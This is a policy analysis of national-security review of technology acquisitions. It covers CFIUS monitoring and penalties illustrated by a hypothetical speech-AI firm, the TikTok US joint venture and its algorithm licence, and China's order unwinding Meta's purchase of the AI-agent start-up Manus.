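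Under the audio cap of 5,000 hours a month, the parent could collect 200,000 hours of labelled recordings in 40 months, as many as Tarn has in its own dataset. It could then train a competing model on them without access to Tarn's model weights. A lower cap would slow this but make the service less useful to honest customers. The government could forbid such training, but Tarn's monitors would then need access to the parent's laboratory abroad.

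The terms work best if the government mainly needs time. Three years of protection helps a lot if the speaker-recognition technology will be common by then. If a foreign intelligence service could do serious harm with today's model, the government would be wiser to block the sale.

### What a monitor can check

At least one government agency monitors each American agreement. Officials first meet with the company to explain the terms, and the company writes detailed procedures and trains its staff. It then sends the agencies regular reports and must tell them about actual or suspected breaches. Many agreements add outside auditors or a third-party monitor. CFIUS can require these auditors and monitors to disclose conflicts of interest, which matters because a monitor who depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient.

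CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions at the end of 2025. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, about half the 79 they made in 2024, according to Pillsbury. At the 2025 rate, each agreement would get a visit about once every six years on average. Officials also rely on reports and audits, and presumably visit the riskiest companies more often. But a small company like Tarn could complete its three-year term without a visit.

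On a visit, officials interview executives and ordinary employees, inspect records and systems, and test the access controls on buildings and computers. At Tarn, they could compare the access log with the list of 15 engineers and try to reach the protected network from an ordinary office computer. Payroll records and building passes would show whether 25 technical staff worked there. An auditor could rebuild the model from the escrow deposit and compare its results with those of the live product.

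The same auditor could not prove that nobody had made an extra copy. If the buyer had to delete weights that it already held, the auditor could inspect every server and backup on the company's list and confirm that the files were gone, but would miss a copy on an unlisted drive. Tarn could make small, harmless changes to each recipient's copy of the weights to make a leaked file traceable to its source, but this helps only if the leak is discovered, and further training might remove the marks.

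No test can show that an engineer has forgotten a method. Officials can only restrict what the engineer does with it, for instance by keeping anyone who has read Tarn's code from working on the parent's competing product for a year. An auditor could check work assignments but not informal conversations between colleagues. Controlling access at the start is therefore more useful than ordering deletion afterwards.

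Monitoring also has to end at some point, since old technology loses its value while the company keeps paying for audits. CFIUS ended 23 agreements and sets of conditions in 2025. It cleared about 7 per cent of notices with mitigation that year, down from about 14 per cent in 2022. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) notes that the Trump administration wants to stop using open-ended agreements for investments from foreign adversaries, but that the decline in mitigation began before it took office. An end date suits Tarn's code better than its recordings, because information about a caller's illness may remain sensitive for decades.

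### Fines, forced sales and prison

The maximum CFIUS fine for each serious violation depends on when the parties signed the agreement. For agreements from 26 December 2024 onwards, a rule in the Federal Register (2024) sets it at the greatest of four amounts:

- $5 million
- the value of the violator's interest in the American business at the time of the deal
- the value of that interest at the time of the violation
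- the value of the deal

Suppose the buyer paid $100 million for an American Tarn that was worth $300 million when the buyer broke the agreement. The maximum penalty would be $300 million per violation, compared with $100 million under the previous rule.

CFIUS's largest published fine is the $60 million that T-Mobile paid in 2024. CFIUS issued only two civil penalties between 1975 and 2022, then published three in 2023 and four in 2024. Its 2025 report disclosed none, though the law firm Pillsbury notes that there may have been some. For first-time, accidental breaches that did no harm, officials often send a letter that can count against the company if it breaches again.

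A fine deters a breach only if the buyer expects officials to discover it. If Tarn's buyer could gain $20 million by secretly copying the speaker recognition, and thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught, a $100 million fine would cost it only $10 million on average. An access log that raised the chance to one in three would deter the buyer more than a modest increase in the fine.

A serious breach can also lead to a forced sale, because it lets CFIUS reopen a deal it has cleared. Other remedies include a court order, a binding plan to fix the problem and a duty to file future deals for up to five years. Forced sales can take a long time. In 2023, CFIUS fined two parties for missing their deadlines to sell, but it kept the fines to $200,000 and $100,000, partly because the pandemic had made buyers hard to find.

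Criminal law gives individuals a stronger reason to comply. Breaching a British final order can lead to five years in prison, and the company can face a fine of £10 million or 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An American who sends controlled code abroad without a licence risks up to 20 years in prison under export law. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* describes rising penalties for export violations and pending legislation that could raise the fines further.

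All of these threats depend on the buyer having money or people in the country, where officials can seize or arrest them. A large buyer with local customers has much to lose. If the buyer's only local asset is Tarn, it could copy everything, abandon the company and ignore the fine. The government could guard against this by making the buyer leave part of the price, say $20 million, in a domestic bank until the conditions expire.

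### Challenging a decision in court

No court can review the President's security finding or choice of remedy (Kaniecki, Chang and colleagues, 2025, in *Foreign Investment Review*). But Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, found a way to challenge the procedure. In 2012, President Obama ordered it to sell four wind farm projects in Oregon, which it had bought before CFIUS reviewed the purchase.

In July 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the order had deprived Ralls of its property without due process, according to *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014). Lawfare explains that the judges found no clear sign that Congress had meant to block constitutional claims about the process. Ralls could present evidence to CFIUS, but it could not answer the committee's concerns without knowing what they were. The court held that the government must tell a company about the planned decision, show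 it the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

Ralls won access to evidence but did not win the right to keep the wind farms. The government later produced unclassified documents (vLex, *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*), and the parties settled in 2015. An analysis published by JD Supra calls the ruling narrow, partly because Ralls already owned the projects. Most buyers file for review before closing, when they may not yet have any constitutionally protected property. A buyer of Tarn who closed before filing would have a stronger due process claim but would also risk a forced sale.

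The ruling can still help in negotiations. Another analysis on JD Supra suggests that CFIUS may have to make its reviews more of a "two-way street". If Tarn's buyer learned that officials were worried about one supplier with access to the recordings, it could offer to replace that supplier, but it could not do this if the evidence was classified.

British courts can review whether a minister's order is lawful, but they give ministers wide discretion on security. In 2024 the High Court rejected a challenge by the investment company LetterOne, which ministers had ordered to sell the broadband company Upp. Kyndryl similarly lost an early ruling in Rotterdam over Solvinity, though the Dutch judge pressed the government to consider milder measures.

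Investment treaties let some foreign investors seek compensation from a state before an international tribunal. They often protect only investments that already exist, so a buyer whose purchase never closed may have no claim. Many pairs of countries, including the United States and China, have no such treaty. In 2020, Global Telecom, an Egyptian company, lost a claim over a Canadian security review that it said had stopped it from taking control of a mobile phone company.

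Investors have done better when a government's security argument covered only part of what it did. In 2016 a tribunal found that India had needed, for security purposes, about 60 per cent of the satellite spectrum it took back from a company called Devas, and that it owed the investors compensation for the rest. The investors have spent years trying to collect. Even a successful claim usually brings money rather than the company, so it would not give Tarn's buyer access to the model.

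Trade law is less useful to a private buyer, because only governments can bring cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO agreements let a country take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel held that it could review whether those circumstances existed, then accepted Russia's defence of its restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russian territory.

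In 2022 WTO panels rejected the United States' national security justification for its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed, but the WTO's appeal body has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so the rulings never took effect. Those disputes concerned goods, while the purchase of a company like Tarn would mainly raise questions under the WTO's services agreement, which has a similar security exception. A government could use such a case to press another government, but the buyer would probably have abandoned the deal long before a panel ruled.

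## TikTok: selling a business without selling its algorithm

The United States ordered ByteDance, the Chinese company that created the short-video app TikTok, to sell TikTok's American business, but China required an export licence for the software that had made the app successful. The deal closed in January 2026 and is the main precedent for a sale that one country demands and another can limit.

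TikTok's recommendation algorithm chooses the next video for each user and learns from what that person watches, follows and comments on. About 170 million Americans used TikTok when Congress acted against it in 2024, so its owner, ByteDance, held a great deal of information about them.

### China's hold over the algorithm

China restricted exports of personalised recommendation technology in August 2020, three weeks into the first American attempt to force a sale. ByteDance could still sell TikTok, but it now needed a Chinese licence to transfer the algorithm to an American buyer.

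This gave China a veto over the most valuable part of the sale. American officials could punish ByteDance for failing to sell, but they could not issue the Chinese licence. If China refused the licence, ByteDance would have to close the business, sell it without the algorithm or break Chinese law.

The timing suggests that Chinese officials had TikTok in mind, although they were also revising other parts of the catalogue, and the entries they added in 2020 also cover the breeding of cashmere goats. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains that each entry's number begins with the year in which officials added it.

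### The plan to store American data with Oracle

ByteDance did not sell in 2020, and TikTok later tried to satisfy American officials without a sale. Under a plan called Project Texas, the American software company Oracle would store US users' data in its cloud and inspect TikTok's code. A separate unit, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), would control access to the data, and its board would report to CFIUS instead of ByteDance.

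Oracle began reviewing TikTok's recommendation algorithm in August 2022, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2022). TikTok (2025) said its plan gave Oracle access to the full source code and let only approved USDS staff see protected data.

Employees could still get around these barriers. Patrick Spaulding Ryan, who led TikTok's security compliance until June 2022, told Fortune (2024) that staff routinely shared American users' data through messaging and management software that ByteDance controlled. Ryan left before Oracle's reviews began, but a second former employee, who stayed until early 2023, gave a similar account.

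TikTok's code was also too large to inspect quickly. Its algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines, and a Justice Department official told a court that Oracle estimated a review would take three years. Reviewers would have to read about 1.8 million lines a day while ByteDance's engineers kept changing the code. The official also doubted that a review could prove the features would serve only commercial purposes. The government rejected TikTok's proposed security agreement as insufficient, according to Midpage's *TikTok Inc. v. Merrick Garland*.

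### The divestment law and the Supreme Court

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act became law on 24 April 2024. It bars app stores, hosting services and other companies from helping to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless the President determines that ByteDance has made a "qualified divestiture".

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, quotes the two conditions for such a sale. First, a foreign adversary must no longer control the app, which means, among other things, that Chinese owners must hold less than 20 per cent. Second, the sale must rule out any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former Chinese-controlled affiliates, including an agreement to share data or "any cooperation with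 respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm".

Congress did not require the buyer to acquire ByteDance's algorithm. A buyer could build a new one without a Chinese licence, but might lose many users if the new algorithm's recommendations were worse.

ByteDance and TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the appeals court that first heard the case, upheld the law under strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a restriction on speech to pass. The Supreme Court also upheld it unanimously on 17 January 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*).

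In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the Supreme Court applied a test that was easier for the government to meet. According to the law firm Dorsey, the justices assumed the First Amendment applied but treated the law as content-neutral because it singled out TikTok for its foreign control, not its videos. They accepted the aim of preventing China from collecting data on 170 million Americans. They found the law not substantially broader than this aim required, since TikTok could keep operating after a sale that ended Chinese control. The ruling therefore rested on protecting data, not on the separate fear that China might manipulate what Americans watched.

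ByteDance had until 19 January 2025 to sell. TikTok went offline in the United States the day before, then returned within hours when President-elect Trump promised more time. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the parties had made significant progress, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*. Trump issued five orders delaying enforcement between January and September.

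The law also required binding agreements before an extension. Fortune (2025) reported that TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, did not tell staff until December 2025 that the companies had signed such agreements with the main investors.

App stores that continued to offer TikTok risked fines of up to $5,000 per American user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. The Justice Department assured Apple in a letter that the company had not broken the law and gave up any claims against it.

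### What the joint venture received

On 22 January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over parts of the American business. *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, a press release from the American investment firm Silver Lake, gives the ownership shares. Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, hold 15 per cent each. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, and other investors hold the remaining 35.1 per cent. Most of the seven directors are American, but the board also includes Chew, who still runs TikTok's global business.

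A Congressional Research Service analysis found that ByteDance still owns the algorithm's intellectual property and licenses a copy to the joint venture, according to the legislative news service Legis1. The press release describes how the joint venture will retrain the algorithm but does not mention a licence. In September 2025, a senior White House official told reporters that Oracle would receive a copy of the algorithm and inspect it fully, according to Fortune (2025).

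ByteDance also kept much of the commercial side. The joint venture announced that "TikTok global's U.S. entities" would manage advertising, marketing and e-commerce. MLex's *TikTok sets up USDS joint venture under Trump executive order* (2026) identifies ByteDance as the owner of those entities. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)* describes a memo telling some American staff that they would work for a ByteDance company instead of the joint venture.

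Other details come from *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), part of a lawsuit against the deal. In it, the lawyer Brendan Ballou presents the claims of two investors in rival companies and an anonymous former ByteDance employee. No court has ruled on their allegations, and the table lists them separately from the published terms.

| Asset | Published terms | Reported or alleged |
|---|---|---|
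| Algorithm | The joint venture retrains, tests and updates it on American users' data in Oracle's cloud | Reported: ByteDance owns it and licenses a copy |
| Source code | The joint venture reviews it continuously with Oracle's help | Alleged: ByteDance's engineers still maintain and develop the app |
| User data | Oracle stores it in the United States, and ByteDance staff may not retrieve it directly | Alleged: ByteDance staff receive aggregated data for testing and advertising |
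| Advertising and e-commerce | TikTok's global business manages them | Reported: some American staff stayed with ByteDance to do this work |

The investors paid about $14 billion, according to the lawsuit, while analysts had valued the American business at $40 billion to $50 billion. The petitioners attribute the low price to political favouritism and allege that the White House turned away a rival offer of $20 billion. But ByteDance also kept part of the business, namely the algorithm's intellectual property and the advertising operations. If that explains much of the gap, ByteDance accepted a lower sale price in return for later income.

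### Whether a licence satisfies the American law

ByteDance's stake is just below the legal limit. It is much harder to judge whether the deal ended ByteDance's operational relationship with TikTok's US business, and the law leaves that decision to the President. In September 2025 Trump determined that the planned sale would qualify once the parties signed the final agreements. According to the House Republican Policy Committee, he reasoned that the joint venture would control the operation of the algorithm, the code and content moderation. On this view, ByteDance can own the algorithm without cooperating in its operation.

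Both supporters and opponents of the law have questioned whether the arrangement complies with it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a think tank that backed the law in court, argues that the arrangement probably exposes the joint venture to legal liability. In a letter to the joint venture, Senator Edward Markey (2026), who opposed the law as rushed, called the licence exactly the kind of continuing relationship that Congress wanted to prohibit.

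ByteDance's continuing role depends largely on whether it handed over one copy of the algorithm or keeps supplying updates. After a single transfer, the joint venture could develop its version alone, and the two algorithms would gradually diverge. Regular updates would keep the American app closer to the global one, but each would involve ByteDance again. Senator Markey asked the joint venture which arrangement it had agreed to and requested a copy of the licence.

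TikTok's argument in 2024 makes a full separation from ByteDance less plausible. The company told the D.C. Circuit that a new team would need years to learn the code, and would also need ByteDance's software tools, which the law prohibited it from using. TikTok had a reason to exaggerate the difficulty because it was trying to overturn the law. But the joint venture now has to either explain how it solved the same problem within months or admit that it still depends on ByteDance.

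Updates also create a security problem. Markey describes a scenario in which ByteDance hides a harmful change in an urgent security fix. The joint venture would have to either install the fix before reviewing it properly or leave users exposed during the review.

Retraining addresses part of the manipulation risk. Training new weights from scratch on American data would remove any bias hidden in ByteDance's old weights, while only adjusting the old weights could leave some of it in place. Neither method would remove a rule in the code that, for example, ranks videos about Tibet lower. Retraining could even preserve the effect of such a rule, because the training data would contain little evidence that users liked videos they had rarely seen. The joint venture has not explained which parts it will retrain or when.

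The deal therefore protects Americans' data, the aim that the Supreme Court relied on, better than it secures the algorithm. Even if Oracle kept every American record out of ByteDance's reach, the joint venture could still be running an algorithm with a bias that nobody had noticed.

### Whether China allowed a technology export

China's export rules cover licensing a technology as well as selling it, so if the reports that TikTok's algorithm was licensed are right, the deal was probably a technology export that China permitted. Trump publicly thanked President Xi for "ultimately, approving the Deal", but that does not establish whether China issued a formal export licence or attached conditions.

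The result was fairly good by China's own test, because a Chinese company still owns the technology and the American buyers need its permission to use it. ByteDance also keeps earning from TikTok in the United States, and Fortune (2026) observed that the arrangement looked a lot like the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

China gave up some secrecy, since the joint venture's engineers can learn how the algorithm works by retraining it. But Oracle had been able to read the source code since the earlier plan, so China's veto came too late to keep the whole design secret from Americans. The veto was more useful for stopping a buyer from owning the algorithm and perhaps selling it to others.

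If ByteDance improves the algorithm in Beijing, it may need Chinese permission again to send the new version to the joint venture, and American law discourages the joint venture from accepting it. Together, the two countries' rules make the American and global algorithms more likely to diverge, even if both companies would prefer to share improvements.

A licence like this would give less leverage to a seller whose product changes slowly. TikTok's algorithm needs updating as new videos appear and tastes change. Tarn's transcription model could remain useful for years without updates, so a foreign licensee would have less reason to stay on good terms with Tarn or its government.

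### What outsiders can check

The joint venture has promised transparency reports and certification by outside cybersecurity experts. Markey found in May 2026, four months after the deal closed, that the venture had disclosed little about the code review or the retraining. Without seeing the licence, outsiders cannot tell who may change the algorithm or what happens if ByteDance ends the agreement.

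The lawsuit cites public listings in the American app stores, which give TikTok Pte. Ltd., a ByteDance subsidiary, as the app's publisher. It also notes that the app has the same Apple identification number in the United States as in Russia and Pakistan. This is good evidence that the companies still share the app on people's phones, but weaker evidence that they share the algorithm, which can run on separate servers in each country.

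Researchers could also create test accounts and record which videos TikTok recommends. This might reveal a strong bias, but it would not show whether the bias came from a deliberate instruction, the training data or other users' tastes.

The government has accepted the joint venture's own description. In July 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a 2022 ban on TikTok on federal government devices did not cover the new version. It reasoned that the ban applied only to apps from companies ByteDance controlled, and it relied on a letter from the joint venture's general counsel for its facts. The office acknowledged that different facts could call its reading of the ban into question. In August the White House budget director lifted the ban in *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026).

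Experts quoted in *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, saw this as a sign that the earlier restrictions had depended largely on ownership and geopolitics. They have a point about ownership, since Oracle's cloud and code reviews were already part of the plan that American officials had rejected, and the most obvious change since then is who owns the business. But new owners can matter for security, because they can refuse an order from Beijing that a ByteDance subsidiary would have to follow.

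The lawsuit is still open. In May 2026 the government asked the D.C. Circuit to dismiss it, arguing that the petitioners had sued too late and had not shown that the deal harmed them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*. The investors could find it hard to show harm. They cite a 0.7 per cent fall in the share price of Alphabet, which owns TikTok's rival YouTube, but the fall was small and could have had many causes. The former ByteDance employee, who lost a job and holds ByteDance stock, may have a stronger claim.

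In July the court left the request for the judges hearing the full case to decide. The petitioners want the court to declare Trump's approval unlawful and order the Attorney General to investigate. If they win, ByteDance may have to separate more completely from the joint venture, but the court cannot force China to allow the sale of the algorithm.

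## Manus: a relocated company and a sale that was reversed

China could limit the sale of TikTok because ByteDance still controlled the algorithm from China. China seemed to have less power over the sale of Manus, a start-up whose AI agent carries out tasks such as research with little human help. Manus had moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore before Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought it in December 2025. Four months later China ordered the parties to undo the purchase, and by September 2026 Manus was independent again.

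### From Beijing to Singapore

Xiao Hong, who had earlier run a software company in Wuhan, founded Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022. Its first product was a browser extension that gave users several AI models in one place (Deutscher, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, 2026). Engineers at the Beijing company also built the early version of the Manus agent, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in an analysis that Chambers published.

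In 2023 the founders added a foreign ownership structure. *Steering the Ship*, an account by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, disguises the companies' names. It describes a second Beijing company, which was held through Hong Kong and did the research, and a Singapore company, which ran the business abroad.

Manus launched its agent in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark. The investment was controversial in Washington. John Cornyn, a Republican senator, criticised Benchmark for subsidising America's "biggest adversary in AI", according to Fortune (2025). An American rule in force since January 2025 restricts some investments in Chinese AI companies.

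In mid-2025 Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) explains the move as a way around American investment restrictions. A former employee said that Manus had also dropped a planned partnership with the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore*. But Zhong Lun reports that the founders' Chinese companies still existed after their teams had gone.

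Other Chinese start-ups have done something similar, and critics call the practice "Singapore washing". *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes companies that set up abroad to reach foreign investors and face lighter rules while still using Chinese engineers and data. Manus went further and left China almost completely.

By December 2025 Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million. Meta bought it on 29 December. The companies never published the price, but press reports put it at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. A Meta spokesperson promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China. That promise may have reassured American politicians, but Chinese officials also learned from it that China would keep no share in the company.

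### From an inquiry to an order

On 8 January 2026 a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) said the ministry would work with other departments to check whether the deal complied with the rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* translates the statement and cites a Financial Times report that officials were already considering whether Manus's move to Singapore and later sale had needed an export licence. Geopolitechs thought China might not penalise Manus, since the company seemed to have left the country entirely.

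In March Chinese officials summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao. Catenaa reports that the authorities then prohibited both from travelling abroad. The Wall Street Journal, whose account Chambers follows, says officials interviewed two executives and advised them not to leave the country for the time being, but did not formally ban them from leaving. The difference may have mattered little to the founders, because few people would ignore such advice while officials were investigating their company. MOFCOM said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. Decree No. 841, which created a specific exit ban for breaches of technology rules, did not take effect until September.

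The order came on 27 April from the office that runs foreign investment security reviews at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning agency. In a single sentence, it prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and required the parties to withdraw the deal. The order gave no reasons and did not name Meta. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) describes it as the first time China had used its investment review measures to unwind a completed deal.

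Lawyers have offered several explanations. Zhou suggests that officials worried about losing advanced agent technology, engineers and data connected with China, and saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid Chinese rules. Zhong Lun emphasises competition between China and the United States. It says the purchase would have given Meta an agent when it had none comparable, and encouraged other Chinese start-ups to follow the same route.

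The data explanation is the hardest to assess, because Manus had given up its Chinese business and by August 2026 was storing its data in the United States and Singapore. Zhong Lun's explanation fits the facts better, but it is mostly about protecting an industry. If the law had allowed Meta to go to court, the court might have asked how protecting an industry amounts to national security.

### The investment review measures

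China's Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investments have been in force since 18 January 2021. The NDRC and MOFCOM jointly lead the reviews. According to the translation in Baker McKenzie's *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020), the measures cover investment that foreigners make "directly or indirectly" in China, including purchases of a Chinese company's shares or assets, if the investment could affect national security.

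A buyer must declare a deal in advance if the target works in defence. In other important sectors, including information technology, internet services and "key technologies", the buyer must declare it if the deal bears on national security and gives the buyer actual control. A buyer has control if it holds at least half the shares or has major influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. An investor with 30 per cent of a Chinese company like Tarn and the right to choose its chief scientist might have to file.

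Officials have 15 working days to decide whether a review is necessary, 30 for an ordinary review and 60 for a special review if the deal still worries them. The total is 105 working days, the same as the British limit, but Chinese officials can extend the special review without the buyer's agreement. The parties are not allowed to close the deal in the meantime.

If officials conclude after a special review that a deal will affect national security, they must prohibit it unless conditions would "eliminate" the effect and the parties accept those conditions in writing. Read literally, the Chinese measures require the conditions to remove the effect completely, whereas an American mitigation agreement can leave some risk in place.

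It is difficult to think of conditions that would have done this for Manus. China could have demanded that the source code stay on Chinese servers, but the company had already moved abroad and Meta wanted to use the technology in its own products. Chinese inspectors would also have had no authority to visit an office in Singapore. By contrast, officials could check fairly easily whether Meta still owned the company. The order does not show whether officials discussed conditions with Meta. Chambers thinks they probably did, because the measures let parties consult officials, answer questions and change their plans during a review.

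Officials can also call in a deal that nobody declared. They set a deadline for the parties to file and, if the parties refuse, order them to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal. Officials can order the same remedy when they prohibit a deal that has already closed. Any company, association or member of the public may suggest a review. The measures set no time limit for calling in an undeclared deal, whereas British ministers normally have at most five years.

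China's Foreign Investment Law does not allow appeals against the decision, either to the authorities or in court. Meta therefore had no way to challenge it, whereas in the United States the wind farm company Ralls at least won access to the unclassified evidence against it.

### Why officials chose investment review

The rules MOFCOM mentioned in January would probably not have been enough to return Manus to its former owners. O'Melveny explains that export and data rules do not govern who owns a business and give regulators no power to unwind a purchase. If Manus had exported technology without a licence, officials could have punished those responsible and tried to stop further transfers, but Meta would still have owned the company, its Singapore contracts and everything its staff developed next.

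It was also unclear whether Manus had needed an export licence. The most relevant entry Chambers found in China's export catalogue covers speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interfaces, but only those designed specifically for Chinese and China's minority languages. Manus sold a general-purpose agent to customers abroad. The ministries did not propose restricting advanced agents until October 2026, in Announcement No. 48, almost a year after the sale.

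Merger law gives China power over ownership, and press reports suggested officials had considered using it. But the market regulator would have needed evidence that the deal harmed competition, and O'Melveny notes that it would have had to publish its reasoning. Investment review let officials act faster and keep their reasons secret.

### Whether Meta had invested in China

One obvious objection to the order is that an American company had bought a Singaporean one. Dacheng had doubted whether the measures would apply, because they cover investment in China and Manus no longer had offices or a team there.

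The law firm Zhong Lun argues that Manus never validly left China, because its founders moved algorithms, data and other assets to Singapore without registering an outbound investment, obtaining an export licence or passing a data security assessment. In the firm's view, the assets still belonged to a Chinese enterprise, so Meta indirectly invested in China when it gained control of them by buying the Singapore company.

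This argument depends on whether the founders needed each approval, and the order contains no finding that they did. The consequences of a missing approval also depend on whether the technology was restricted. A contract to export restricted technology has no effect without a licence, so the Chinese company might still own any restricted code transferred without one. If Manus's code was unlisted, failing to register would have broken a rule but would not have cancelled the transfer.

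The theory also covers only part of what Meta bought. The code that the engineers wrote in Singapore never belonged to a Beijing company, nor did the customers who signed up after the move. No one can own staff. If officials had relied on Zhong Lun's theory alone, they might have had to separate the old code from the new, which would have been very hard in a product that changes every week.

Chambers suggests a broader interpretation. The order refers to a "project" and not to shares in a particular company, which may mean that officials treated the Beijing research, the move and the sale as one continuous business. Under this interpretation, officials don't have to trace each file. But it could cover almost any company with Chinese founders and early research in China, and Chambers concedes that the order does not explain how the law connects the project's Chinese origins with a sale abroad.

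A narrower argument for Chinese jurisdiction rests on the surviving Beijing companies. If the group Meta bought still owned one of them, Meta had indirectly acquired a company in China, which is what the measures describe. That would give China jurisdiction even if the company was an empty shell. It would not obviously justify undoing the whole purchase, though, since Meta could have returned that company and kept the rest.

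Governments sometimes block deals between foreign companies. In 2001 the European Commission prohibited a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, because of its effects on European markets. The European rules had published turnover thresholds, so the companies could work out in advance that they had to file. A buyer considering Manus in 2025 had no such threshold to check, and buyers still cannot tell from the order how many Chinese connections would lead to a similar one.

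### Why Meta complied

Meta is based in California, and Manus was based in Singapore. Chinese officials could not seize either company's main assets. Under the measures, parties who fail to declare a deal or who break its conditions risk a bad credit record and joint penalties from government departments, but there are no set fines. Meta's reasons for obeying are not public, so they can only be inferred from what it stood to lose.

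The founders may be part of the answer. Two of them apparently could not leave China, so Meta lacked reliable access to the people who led the company it had bought. The founders also had more to fear from defying the order than Meta did, and Meta would have struggled to run Manus well against their wishes.

Meta also had advertising revenue to protect. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but many Chinese companies advertise on them to reach customers abroad. Chinese officials could have made that harder, though nobody has published evidence that they threatened to.

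Complying was also fairly cheap. By June, Manus's early investors were reportedly ready to pay Meta about what it had spent. Meta would lose Manus's future growth and several months of work, but it might recover the $2 billion. A buyer with no Chinese customers and no offer of a refund might have been more willing to resist.

### Separating Manus from Meta

Meta had already begun to integrate Manus when the order arrived. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June Meta put up a data firewall between the two companies and told its staff to stop using the agent. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that Meta had fully cut operational and data-sharing ties. By then the two companies had been combined for more than five months.

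Meta's *Manage your Manus AI connection in Accounts Centre* explains that people who joined Manus through Facebook shared information from their Meta accounts with it. The separation therefore had to deal with that information as well as the Manus data that Meta held.

On 11 August, Manus announced that it would delete data certain users had generated since the day of the purchase. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) attributes the deletion to the separation from Meta and to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", which it does not name. The deletion ran from 23 to 24 August.

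The effect on a user depended mainly on when they had opened their account, as Manus' *Service Change Overview* (2026) sets out:

| Affected user's account | What Manus deleted |
|---|---|
| Opened before the purchase, with no change to the user's details since | Tasks created or updated since the purchase, and links to other services |
| Opened since the purchase, or with details changed since then | The whole account and everything in it |

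Affected users could download a backup beforehand and restore it from 25 August. Manus cancelled and refunded subscriptions these users had started since the purchase. Users elsewhere kept everything and did not have to do anything.

The cut-off date fits the Chinese requirement to restore the situation before the investment. But the deletion applied only in certain places, which suggests another cause, because an order to erase the effects of the purchase would presumably apply to users everywhere. Manus published its deadlines in American and European time as well as Singapore time, so some affected users probably lived in America and Europe. Privacy or data security law there may have made it easier for users to move their own data than for one company to transfer it to the other. An American user who restored a backup had much the same data on Manus's servers as before, so the deletion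 changed how Manus had obtained the data more than what it held.

Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September, and Manus said that its founding team would continue to lead it.

### The price, the new owners and what Meta may have kept

Press reports describe at least two plans to pay for the buyback. In May the three founders were considering raising about $1 billion from outside investors and covering any gap with their own money, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Quartz (2026). A month later, The Information reported that early Chinese backers, including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, planned to buy the company for the $2 billion Meta had paid, according to Reuters' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*. In July Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder, according to Dina's *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (2026). Neither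 Meta nor Manus has confirmed the final price.

On 8 October Manus's parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Two Chinese investment firms, Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. It is unclear from the announcement whether any of this money went to Meta. The round reportedly valued Manus at $4 billion. If the investors had bought it back for $2 billion, its value had doubled within months. One reason may be that its annualised revenue had reportedly grown to about $500 million by June, five times the figure when Meta bought it.

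The reversal did not restore the old ownership exactly. Before the sale, Benchmark owned shares in Manus and a Benchmark partner sat on the board. Mullick (2026), in *Meta faces $2 billion buyback as China orders reversal*, reported that Benchmark was not expected to join the buyback. Manus has considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). It plans to hire in China again as well as abroad, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). Manus may therefore end up with closer ties to China than it had just before Meta bought it.

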